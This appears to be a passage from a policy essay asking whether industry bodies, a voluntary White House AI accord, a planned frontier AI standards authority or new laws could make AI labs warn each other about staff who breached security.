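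Forum members may share information about vulnerabilities, dangerous capabilities and threats, including "potential threat actors" who might try to gain unauthorised access to models. An engineer who stole weights could fit that description. But the agreement permits only nine uses of shared information, which include detecting threats and responding to incidents but not deciding whom to hire. xAI also isn't a member, so its complaint about Li would not have reached OpenAI through the Forum.

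The Forum's advice on reporting incidents would also apply to breaches by staff. The Forum warns that companies report inconsistently when definitions are vague, and unreliably when deadlines leave no time for analysis. A lab that had to report every suspected breach within a few days might name people before it knew what they had done.

xAI did sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, as did Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four parts: controls on models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of these deals with staff who change labs. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, so they could add a standard question for candidates. But the accord is voluntary, and its signatories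 had already adopted several of its practices, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. It may not persuade them to do anything they would rather avoid.

A third possible host is a standards body that doesn't exist yet. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the biggest AI companies were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Its reported name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it is modeled on FINRA, which runs the brokers' misconduct records. The founders hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

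The plans concern models and the companies that build them. According to 李's Chinese summary of the reporting, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the plans include support for outside testing, rules for reporting incidents, follow-up on labs' voluntary commitments and accreditation of auditors. The authority could add job references to that list, but without legal backing like FINRA's, it could bind only the labs that joined. Meta isn't expected to be part of its first round of evaluations.

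California's SB 53 and Senator Grassley's whistleblower bill protect lab employees who report dangers, but neither makes a lab tell a worker's next employer about a breach. The policy proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have the US government set hazard levels for models and put independent examiners inside the companies. Those steps alone would not tell a lab about an applicant's past. But if a law also required labs to give references for former employees, examiners with access to personnel files could check whether the old lab had left anything out.
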